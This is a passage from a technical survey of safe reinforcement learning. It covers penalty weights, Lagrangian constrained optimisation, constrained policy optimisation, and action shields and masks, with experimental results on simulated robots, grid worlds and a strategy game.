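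No single penalty weight suits every task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a series of weights. The largest that kept more than 75 per cent of the unpenalised return was 1 in a small navigation puzzle, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for the ant. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains a therapy chatbot with a relative of PPO, uses a weight of 0.1. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training, while a weight of zero raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43.

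A quadratic penalty on costs above a limit becomes very weak near the limit, so a finite weight usually leaves costs somewhat above it. *CSPO* (2026) notes that such penalties match the true constraint only as the weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make gradients noisier and policies overcautious.

### From a price to a limit

Most designers would find it easier to name an acceptable number of accidents than a price for each. The *constrained Markov decision process* lets them do so. The environment reports a *cost* separately from the reward, for example 1 for each step in a hazard, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total:

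$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J$ is the expected return as before, and $J_C$ is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. The limit applies to the average over episodes. With $d = 25$, a policy can spend 25 steps in hazards in every episode, or 100 in every fourth episode and none in the others.

*Lagrangian* methods turn the limit back into a penalty but let the algorithm set its size. They maximise

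$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

where the *multiplier* λ is the current price of a unit of cost. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for PPO. The program estimates one advantage for reward, $\hat{A}_r$, and another for cost, $\hat{A}_c$, and runs the usual clipped update on the mixture $\hat{A}_r - \lambda \hat{A}_c$. After each round it compares the average cost of recent episodes, $\hat{J}_C$, with the limit and adjusts the multiplier with a step size η:

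$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. In the machine example, nobody has to know that 100 is the critical value, because the multiplier keeps rising until accidents become rare enough. Many programs also divide the mixture by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't inflate the whole update, a technique from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). The division doesn't change the balance within a batch, so at $\lambda = 100$ one accident still weighs as much as 100 units of reward.

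*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) cites proofs that a Lagrangian method can in principle solve the constrained problem exactly, and that the multiplier converges to its ideal value if it changes more slowly than the policy. Both results describe the end point of training, so the agent may still have many accidents before reaching it.

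Suppose that the machine is allowed 0.1 accidents per episode but currently has one. With the step size η at 0.035, a value that Spoor and colleagues use, the multiplier rises by 0.0315 per round and needs about 3,200 rounds to reach 100. If the designer records each accident as a cost of 100 instead of 1 and scales the limit to match, the critical multiplier falls from 100 to 1, and the first round overshoots it. The designer therefore still faces the sizing problem, now in choosing the step size and the scale of the costs.

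OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a library of safe learning algorithms, warns that a large starting value or step size for the multiplier may give low reward, while smaller ones may let the agent break the constraint. Tomilin and colleagues found Lagrangian PPO less sensitive to these choices. Its costs stayed near the limit under most settings they tried, and its reward depended more on ordinary PPO settings. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, lowering the clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward from 34 or less to about 81. All their tasks share a cost limit of 25, which may be why one range of step sizes worked for most of them.

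Even with a well-chosen step size, the multiplier responds late. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and each episode has a cost of 45. Each round adds 0.035 × 20 = 0.7 to the multiplier, or 7 over ten rounds. If the policy then improves until the episode cost is 15, the multiplier falls by only 0.35 per round and takes 20 rounds to undo that increase. Meanwhile, the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. Once the multiplier has fallen far enough, risky actions again bring more reward than penalty, and costs rise. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as what control engineers call *integral control*, in which the response depends on the accumulated error and therefore lags behind the current one.

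### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) to keep every policy near the limit during training, not only the last. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated advantage among those whose predicted cost is at most $d$ and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most a small number κ. CPO approximates the reward and the cost as linear near the current policy, which makes the problem small enough to solve. The solution includes a new multiplier each time, so none is carried from round to round. If no policy within the KL bound meets the cost limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost. A final check shortens the step if the predicted cost is still too high.

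If each update solved its problem exactly, the next policy's cost would satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. The guarantee is real but loose. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess could be as large as $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy at all can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is empty once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.07.

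CPO did much better in practice than the bound requires. In five combinations of robot and task, it brought costs almost directly to the limit and kept them close to it. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update usually met the limit by the end but over- or under-corrected on the way. With the ant robot, the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 rounds, but when the robot learnt to run, costs rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their return. "Constrained Policy Optimization" argues that a high starting value would not always work, since the multiplier can fall before the agent discovers a new and more dangerous skill.

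They also gave CPO a safety margin. A second network predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and the program added that chance to the cost. Without the margin, CPO slightly exceeded the limit.

### How well the limits hold

By the end of training, Lagrangian PPO keeps its average cost fairly close to the limit. Spoor and colleagues trained it on eight simulated tasks with two limits each, ten times per setting. Over the last 5 per cent of training, the average cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and in the worst of the other four it was 27.75 against a limit of 25. Individual runs varied far more. For the half cheetah with a limit of 400, the average cost was 315 but the standard deviation was 191, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

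In the experiments of Tomilin and colleagues, the final Lagrangian PPO policies averaged less than the permitted cost in 96 per cent of 24 combinations of task and difficulty. PPO with costs subtracted from the reward stayed within the limit in 50 per cent, falling from 88 per cent at the easiest level to 25 per cent at the hardest. PPO that ignored costs did so in 12 per cent. The adjustable penalty is clearly worth having, but it lowered reward considerably. Lagrangian PPO had the best reward among the safe methods in only two of the 24 combinations. A method called P3O, which raises its penalty weight as long as the agent breaks the limit, had the best safe reward in eight but was safe in only 71 per cent.

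These figures describe finished policies, whereas safe exploration concerns behavior during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit of 25, averaged over five runs, for the ordinary multiplier and two replacements. PID control, the remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed, also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast costs are rising. ADRC, Zhang and colleagues' own method, also estimates outside disturbances and tightens the limit gradually.

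| Task | Lagrangian PPO | PID control | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Racing car, reaching goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Car, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Racing car, pushing a box | 58% | 71% | 47% |
| Car, driving in circles | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Ant, walking in circles | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Ant, reaching goals | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

On most car tasks, Lagrangian PPO exceeded its limit in more than half of the training episodes. In the button task, the average cost per episode was 84, more than three times the limit. The ant's results look excellent because an ant that can hardly walk seldom reaches a hazard. The ant that Achiam and colleagues trained was also safe until it could run. ADRC reduced violations on every task, but its gradual tightening, by design, allows some early on. On three of the five car tasks, it still exceeded the limit in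 more than 45 per cent of episodes.

The evidence for PID control is mixed. It helped slightly on five of the seven tasks in the table. In Spoor and colleagues' tests, it kept to the limit in 9 of 16 settings, compared with 12 for the ordinary multiplier. It once averaged a cost of 27 when the limit was 10. However, they tried only one configuration, with the term that responds to rising costs switched off. Tomilin and colleagues also found PID control less safe than the ordinary multiplier, at 79 per cent of tasks.

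Instability is still a common complaint. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) trained Lagrangian PPO to drive a car and found that a fast-growing multiplier led to exploding gradients and large swings in the critic's error. That was a single run of a baseline in a paper that proposes a rival method. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found something similar when an agent had to explore a grid as evenly as possible while avoiding unsafe tiles. A fixed form of penalty kept the agent off those tiles, while the costs of a method with an adjustable multiplier oscillated. Other work trains a network to give each state its own multiplier, so that the penalty can be high at the water's edge and low inland. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*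 (2026), the extra network makes the oscillation worse, and the paper adds a quadratic penalty to damp it.

Some episodes can also have very high costs even when the average is within the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded the costs of a simulated car during training. Under a Lagrangian method the average was about 17, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 64. CPO's results were similar, and an agent with no constraint averaged only 20. The paper's method, which shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains in the current episode, cut the average to 0.2. But when Tomilin and colleagues combined it with PPO, the final policies were safe in only 25 per cent of their tasks.

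A designer who wants no accidents could set the limit to zero. Because costs are never negative, the multiplier could then only rise, and a softmax policy that always keeps some chance of an accident would push it up until reward had little influence on training. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) identifies the underlying weakness that constrained methods can guarantee safety only once the policy has converged. A *shield*, a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, does not depend on what the policy has learnt.

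## The case for correcting the action after the policy has chosen

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes placing a shield either before or after the policy. A shield before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to a mask. A shield after the policy checks the chosen action and corrects it only if it is unsafe. If the island robot's policy picks the step up into the water, the shield might send the robot left instead. The robot stays out of the water, as it would with a mask, but the program has to check only one action and find one safe alternative.

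One of their test cases is a 100-litre water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve can let in 2 litres a second while nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank before the controller may close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A shield placed before the policy removes "open" from the list of available actions, while one placed after the policy keeps the valve closed whenever the policy chooses "open".

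### Replacement and projection

Action replacement pays no attention to which unsafe action the policy proposed. The substitute can be a random member of the safe action set or the output of a *failsafe controller*, for example one that brakes. Action projection looks for the safe action closest to the proposed action $a$:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{b\ \text{safe in}\ s} \lVert a - b \rVert$$

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds and steering angles but not for moves such as "left" and "up". It changes the policy's chosen action as little as possible, but requires solving an optimisation problem during operation.

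The same network can behave quite differently under these methods. Suppose it gives the robot's four moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.05, and that "up" leads into the water.

| Method | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.700 | 0.050 |
| Masking | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Replacement by a random safe move | 0.433 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.283 |
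| Replacement by "down" every time | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.750 |

Masking keeps the network's preference for left over right at four to one. Random replacement shares the 0.7 equally among the three safe moves, which reduces the preference to about one and a half to one, so the robot explores more and makes less use of what it has learnt. Always replacing "up" with "down" makes the robot move down three times out of four, even though the policy rarely picks that move. These distortions shrink as the policy proposes unsafe moves less often. If "up" had a probability of only 0.01, random replacement would add about 0.003 to each safe move.

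The program could also keep drawing from the policy until it gets a safe action. This produces exactly the masked probabilities without a complete mask. In the example it takes 3.3 draws on average, but an untrained network in a large action space might need hundreds. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one.

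Projection concentrates probability at the edge of the safe set. If a policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and speeds above 0.5 are unsafe, about 69 per cent of its proposals exceed the limit, and projection changes them all to exactly 0.5. Krasowski and colleagues found that acting at the edge often left a smaller safe set at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with a very small one. Small rounding errors also made some of their projection problems unsolvable, and the program then had to use an earlier solution or a failsafe controller.

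### One check instead of many

A mask over a list of actions requires a verdict on every entry. For the 1,837,080 actions in Dota 2, a safety check that took a millisecond per action would need half an hour before each move. Replacement with a failsafe controller takes one check, however long the list is. With continuous actions there is no list at all, and a mask needs a description of the whole safe set, whereas a shield after the policy still has only one proposal to judge. (Random replacement gives up part of this advantage if the program has to compute the safe set in order to sample from it.)

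The learning algorithm also stays the same. The shield sits between ordinary PPO and the environment, and PPO treats it as part of the environment. No one has to store masks or rescale probabilities, so mismatched masks can't cause errors in the probability ratio. This kind of shield even works with a policy that has already been trained without one.

Correction also makes it far less dangerous to learn from penalties. Without a shield, the robot is penalized only after it has gone into the water. With a shield, the program can subtract the penalty when the policy proposes moving into the water, even though the robot goes left instead. In the example above, with all else equal, a penalty of 1 lowers the probability of "up" from 0.70 to about 0.63 in one average gradient step of size 1. The network learns where the boundary is, and the shield keeps its remaining unsafe proposals from causing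 accidents.

### Which action PPO should learn from

After a correction, the program has a proposed action and an executed one, and it must decide which to record. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

- the proposed action, with the reward that followed
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty for the intervention
- the executed action, with the reward that followed
- both, so that each correction produces one record of the proposed action with a penalty and another of the executed action without one.

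The policy gradient formula assumes that actions appear in the batch as often as the policy picks them. Recording the executed action breaks this assumption, even though that action earned the reward. With random replacement, the robot moves down 28 per cent of the time, while the policy gives that move a probability of 5 per cent. PPO would put 0.05 in the denominator of the ratio, as if the policy had chosen the move, so "down" would count nearly six times too often.

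The effect is the same drift as in naive masking. If $q$ stands for the executed probabilities and every move earns the same return $c$, it is

$$c\,(q - \pi) = c\,[0.233,\ 0.233,\ -0.7,\ 0.233]$$

One average step lowers the probability of "up" from 0.70 to 0.48 when $c = 1$ and raises it to 0.86 when $c = -1$. (If the shield redraws until it gets a safe action and the program records that action with its unmasked probability, the result is exactly naive masking.) An accurate critic removes the drift, but the average update then leaves the logit for "up" unchanged, so nothing directly trains the policy to stop proposing it.

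The program could repair the ratio by computing the executed probabilities themselves. For random replacement in the example, the probability of going left is

$$q_\theta(\text{left}) = \pi_\theta(\text{left}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\pi_\theta(\text{up})$$

This is differentiable, and a ratio of new to old $q$ gives a correct policy gradient. But the program must determine which of the other actions are unsafe, and if it can do that, it might as well use a mask.

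Recording the proposed action needs no such repair. PPO can treat the shield as part of the environment, in which the action "up" is harmless and happens to move the robot somewhere safe. Let $\psi(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the shield substitutes action $b$, and let $T$ give the probability of each next state. The agent then learns in an environment with

$$T_{\text{shield}}(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe} \\ \sum_b \psi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

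and with rewards changed in the same way. The proposals do come from PPO's own policy, so the usual gradient is correct for this altered environment.

How PPO treats the unsafe move "up" depends on which action the shield substitutes for it. Suppose going left earns 1 and the other safe moves earn 0. If the shield picks a safe move at random, the policy averages 0.433 and proposing "up" averages 1/3, so its advantage is −0.1 and PPO makes it less likely. If the shield always substitutes "left", the policy averages 0.9 and proposing "up" earns 1, so its advantage is +0.1 and PPO makes it more likely. This is harmless while the shield is on. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training, even when the agent has received penalties, because a penalty doesn't guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy.

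The argument that learning still converges with a shield depends on two conditions. When the agent has offered no safe action, the shield must choose a substitute by a fixed rule, because otherwise the effects of the agent's actions would change during training. The agent must also be able to observe the shield's state when it affects which actions are allowed. In the water tank, whether the controller may close the valve at a given water level depends on how recently it opened the valve, so an agent that cannot see the elapsed time will find the results of its actions inconsistent.

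Other algorithms can record the executed action without this trouble. *Off-policy* methods learn from data that another policy collected, and several train a critic to score actions as well as states. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one such method, soft actor-critic (SAC), and argues that its critic should learn from executed actions because those produced the observed transitions. That is right for a critic meant to judge what the machine physically does. A critic trained on proposed actions learns the value of proposing an action to the shield, which is equally well defined. PPO doesn't face this choice because its critic evaluates only states.

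### Does the correction belong to the policy or to the environment?

A designer can treat the shield as the last layer of the policy instead of as part of the environment. Training then differentiates through the correction to compute how a small change in the network's proposed action would change the executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare the two designs mathematically and in experiments. They prove that both have the same optimal value function, so a perfect learner would do equally well with either.

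For some algorithms, the two designs produce identical updates. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for methods such as A2C, which sample actions from the policy and use a critic that sees only the state. Once projection has moved many proposed actions to the same boundary point, the executed actions generally have no convenient probability formula. An unbiased gradient can still be computed from the log-probability of the proposed action, which the environment design also uses. The rewards and the critic's predictions are the same in both designs, so the updates are identical. The proof leaves out PPO because of its extra machinery, but PPO uses the same kind of critic and advantage. If PPO computes its ratio from proposed actions, its clipped objective is also the same under both designs.

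The two designs perform differently with deterministic policies, which output a single action. TD3, an off-policy algorithm that uses such a policy, was tested on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the control of a building's energy use, with seven training runs for each setting. Treating the shield as part of the policy worked slightly better than treating it as part of the environment on the pendulum, but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where some runs failed to converge. With an added term that discourages unsafe proposals, the policy design matched or beat the environment design with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

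The trouble comes from what Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. If 0.5 is the highest safe speed, projection turns proposals of 0.6 and 5.0 into 0.5, so both earn the same reward. Suppose the best speed is 0.3, but the policy's mean is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Almost every proposal is then executed as 0.5, and the reward gives no signal to move the mean towards 0.3. In the policy design, the same problem appears as a derivative of zero, because moving an unsafe proposal slightly closer to the boundary or further from it doesn't change the executed action.

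A penalty can restore the missing signal if its size depends on distance. With a constant penalty, proposals of 0.8 and 1.0 are still equally bad, so a policy whose proposals are all unsafe doesn't learn which direction to move. A penalty proportional to the squared distance from the executed action is 0.09 for 0.8 and 0.25 for 1.0, which pushes the mean back towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, some of them on a real quadrotor, in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones. In their own tests with A2C, such a penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and the quadrotor, helped a little with energy use, and made navigation slightly worse. The shortest path in the navigation task runs close to the obstacles, so a penalty that keeps the agent away from the boundary also keeps it off that path.

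Work from 2026 is still divided over the design. *FAITH* (2026) trains PPO with the environment design. It computes the ratio from the proposed actions and the returns from the results of the corrected ones, and it adds no safety term to the reward. Its shield is a network that is also being trained, but *FAITH* holds it fixed during each policy update, which keeps the environment stable for PPO during that update. A backup policy sometimes acts to collect data for the safety networks, and *FAITH* excludes those episodes from PPO's batch.

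*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also uses PPO but sends gradients back through the correction, so that the policy learns to need fewer and smaller corrections. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) argues against abrupt overrides. When a fixed fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. The paper regards the environment design as a workaround, because many different unsafe proposals still lead to the same result. This objection is fair for a shield without a penalty but weaker for one with a penalty, because the agent then gets a learning signal from the action it proposed.

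*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) gives the best theoretical defence of the environment design. Its results apply to a shield that intervenes only if an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. With this shield, every episode that starts inside the set is safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the shielded one. The best policy in the shielded environment, run with the same shield, achieves as much reward as the best policy that is safe by itself, so the correction does not reduce the reward achievable in the long run.

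The theorem assumes a perfect shield and does not cover how fast the agent learns. The experiments had to approximate the shield. They used SAC to train a simulated car on two tasks, with five runs each. A shield that simulated a safe stop before approving each action allowed no violations. One that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some, but fewer than occurred without a shield. Final returns matched or exceeded those of unshielded SAC. The experiments did not test PPO, whose clipped updates are not guaranteed in general to reach the best policy, so for PPO the theorem shows only that the shield doesn't remove the optimum.

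### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They tested PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, TD3, SAC and DQN, which learns a value for each action in a list. They ran each variant ten times per setting, with 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. The safeguards all used the same set of safe states, and no protected agent violated the safety rules. Unprotected agents violated them during training on both tasks.

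The methods differed little on the pendulum. On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action earned the most reward on average across the five variants, ahead of projection and masking. Penalizing each intervention raised the average for both replacement and projection above that of unprotected agents. The PPO results on the quadrotor are more uneven. The table gives the trained agents' average reward (nearer zero is better) and, in brackets, the share of steps on which the safeguard changed the action.

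| Safeguard and recorded action | Continuous PPO | Discrete PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, proposed | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| Random replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| Random replacement, executed | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) |
| Random replacement, both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| Failsafe replacement, proposed | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) |
| Failsafe replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) |
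| Projection, proposed | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| Projection, proposed with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) |
| Projection, both | −0.39 (57%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| No safeguard | −0.86 | −0.11 |

Recording the executed action gave the lowest reward for both random replacement and projection, in both versions of PPO. After training, the shield still corrected 68 to 86 per cent of actions, which fits the argument that recording the executed action gives the policy no direct incentive to stop proposing unsafe ones. For SAC with random replacement, however, all four choices scored −0.15 or −0.16. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

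The penalty reduced interventions in all six PPO comparisons but raised the reward in only four. It did harm in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, where a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The robot found the optimal path only with a ranked list of three actions and no penalty. That agent used Q-learning, an off-policy method, and the penalty was not tuned for PPO. Still, an intervention penalty changes the reward and can make the agent avoid useful actions near the boundary.

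The benchmark results look bad for masking, but three of the five variants have continuous actions, and these used a simple mask devised for the study, which shrinks the full range of actions to a box around the same centre. Suppose two controls each range from −1 to 1 and an action is safe if their sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The safe actions form a diagonal strip, and the largest box of this kind covers only a seventh of it. This mask therefore removes most of the safe actions, while a shield applied after the policy can use the whole strip. More flexible continuous masks avoid this problem. Even with the box, masking with TD3 scored −0.16 on the quadrotor, better than random replacement at −0.19.

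A mask over a list of discrete actions has no such restriction, yet it also scored lower than random replacement on the quadrotor, with −0.25 against −0.13 for PPO and −0.15 against −0.05 for DQN. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviations of the masked agents' results, which were 0.14 and 0.16. Discrete PPO did better with the mask than with projection or failsafe replacement when none of them used a penalty, so the advantage of random replacement may come from the extra exploration rather than from correcting actions afterwards. Discrete PPO without any safeguard reached −0.11, so the mask may have made this task harder to learn, but two algorithms on one small task are weak evidence against discrete masks in general.

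Two driving studies that Krasowski and colleagues cite had conflicting results when comparing masking with projection. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in adaptive cruise control. Wang (2022) found that a car with a discrete mask reached its goal less often than one with continuous projection, but the masked car had only three actions to choose from.

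## Masking against penalties: exploration and sample efficiency in experiments

Huang and Ontañón made the most direct comparison of masks with penalties in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which a forbidden action wastes a turn but does no other harm. They used PPO to train agents to gather resources on maps of 4×4, 10×10, 16×16 and 24×24 cells. The agent commands a base and a worker that starts near some resources. It earns +1 when the worker harvests a load and another +1 when the worker delivers it to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per setting.

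Some agents trained with a mask that limited them to units they could command and targets they could attack. Others had no mask and received a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for every invalid order. A third group used naive masking. Huang and Ontañón also tested agents without the mask after training them with it. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes, and a return of 40 counts as solving the task.

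| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Naive masking | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

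The masked agents solved every map. They needed about 43,000 steps on the smallest and 92,000 on the largest, so learning time roughly doubled while the number of cells grew 36-fold. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, where −0.01 did best and took about 72,000 steps. A penalty of −0.1 averaged 30, which is what three solved runs and one complete failure would give. A penalty of −1 failed on every map.

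### Why the penalised agents failed

For each order, the agent first chooses a cell, and usually only two cells hold a unit it can command. A random choice is therefore valid 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map (2 of 16 cells) and about 0.3 per cent of the time on the largest (2 of 576).

A useful order is much rarer. Suppose the worker stands beside a single resource. To harvest it, the agent has to pick the worker's cell, then "harvest" from six action types, then the right one of four directions. The chance that a random order gets all three right is 1 in 384 on the smallest map and 1 in 13,824 on the largest. With the mask, half of all random picks land on the worker, so the chance is 1 in 48 on any map. The agent still has to find the action type and direction, because the mask removes only the part of the search that grows with the map.

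The measured times to first reward broadly agree. Masked agents earned their first reward within about 250 to 400 steps on every map. Penalised agents took 2,500 to 3,000 steps on the smallest map and 7,000 to 9,600 on the largest. Their times did not rise steadily with map size, since they took up to 17,000 steps on the 10×10 map but only about 2,000 on the 16×16 map. Some of this variation is probably luck, because there were only four seeds.

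A late first reward cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents on the 16×16 map still had more than 99 per cent of their training left after it. One success hardly changes a policy. A random order on that map harvests the resource about once in 6,144 attempts, and with PPO's clipping, one success might raise the chance only to 1 in 5,120. The agent could easily go several more rounds without another success.

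Negative penalties taught the agents which orders to avoid, but not how to harvest. By the end of training, these agents almost never picked an invalid cell, except on the largest map with a penalty of −1. Idleness was probably the easiest behaviour to learn, because an order that does nothing avoids the penalty, whereas an untrained worker that tries to harvest usually faces the wrong way and incurs it. Huang and Ontañón likewise attribute the poor results at −1 to discouraged exploration. With a penalty of zero, the agents did not even learn to avoid empty cells, and on the largest map they wasted about 198 of their 200 orders on them.

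An infinite penalty would have the same effect as a mask, but only once the policy is optimal. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models trained on chess, also notes this equivalence. In the harvesting task, the largest penalty gave the results furthest from the mask's. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that updates against invalid actions can also lower the probability of valid actions in other states, which may further hinder unmasked training.

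Factory scheduling shows a similar difference. In *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (2026), the reward of a masked PPO agent rose steadily and levelled off after 200,000 steps. Without the mask, the reward stayed unstable and never reached the same level.

### Naive masking and the removed mask

Naive masking did better than expected given its faulty gradient. It solved the three smaller maps and came close on the largest. Its return of 59.61 on the smallest map was the highest in the experiment, and agents on that map learnt to send the worker across it for more resources. The high KL divergence between successive policies under naive masking may have helped exploration on a small map, though nobody tested that explanation.

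Naive masking was slower than correct masking on larger maps. It needed about 153,000 steps on the 16×16 map, compared with 57,000 for the correct mask, and about 246,000 on the largest map, compared with 92,000. Nearly all of masking's advantage over penalties comes from sampling only valid actions. The correct gradient accounts for most of the difference in speed between the two masking methods on the large maps.

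When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents' returns fell and they issued invalid orders. On the largest map, about 150 of the 200 orders in an episode went to cells without a valid unit. These agents still had far higher returns than any penalised agent on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, the agent trained with a penalty of −0.01 had a higher return, 40 against 33.53.

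### Lava and an adversary

Safety masks have to exclude actions that the agent can carry out and may even be rewarded for. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) tested such masks in two grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10 per cent chance of sliding sideways. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. In the other, the agent has to reach the goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary, with the same rewards and an added penalty of 0.01 per step.

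Pranger and Könighofer's software computes the mask before training from an exact model of the grid. For every action in every state, it finds the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The mask forbids actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky one. They compared masked PPO with ordinary PPO, averaging five runs for each setting.

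In the lava environment, the thresholds were 0.01 and 0.001. With either one, the masked agents earned high rewards early and seldom fell into the lava. Ordinary PPO eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. The difference was larger with the adversary, where the threshold was zero and the mask assumed that the adversary would make the worst possible moves. Masked agents quickly learnt to reach the goal, while ordinary PPO never learnt to avoid capture and its reward stayed low.

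The few falls under the mask are expected because the threshold applies to each action separately, the weakness Moldovan and Abbeel objected to. A 1 per cent risk at each step adds up to an 18 per cent chance of falling in over 20 steps.

The experiment compares a mask plus a penalty for falling in with the same penalty alone, and the penalty was small. Suppose a risky route to the goal takes 10 steps and a safe one takes 20. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1, an agent should prefer the risky route if its risk of falling in is below about 5 per cent. With a penalty of 10, that limit would drop to about 0.9 per cent, slightly stricter than the looser mask. A larger penalty might therefore have made the trained agent much safer near the lava, although the agent would still have had to fall in to learn from it.

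*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) limits risk over a whole episode. The agent has a risk budget, the probability of disaster it may still incur. With each action, it also chooses how to divide this budget among the possible next states. For example, if the budget is 0.01 and an action leads to one state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the agent can assign a budget of 0 to the first and 0.1 to the second, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The shield forbids any division whose weighted average exceeds the budget or that assigns a state less risk than the minimum achievable from it. Like a mask, this restricts the agent's choices in advance, but it also enlarges the set of states and actions the agent has to learn about.

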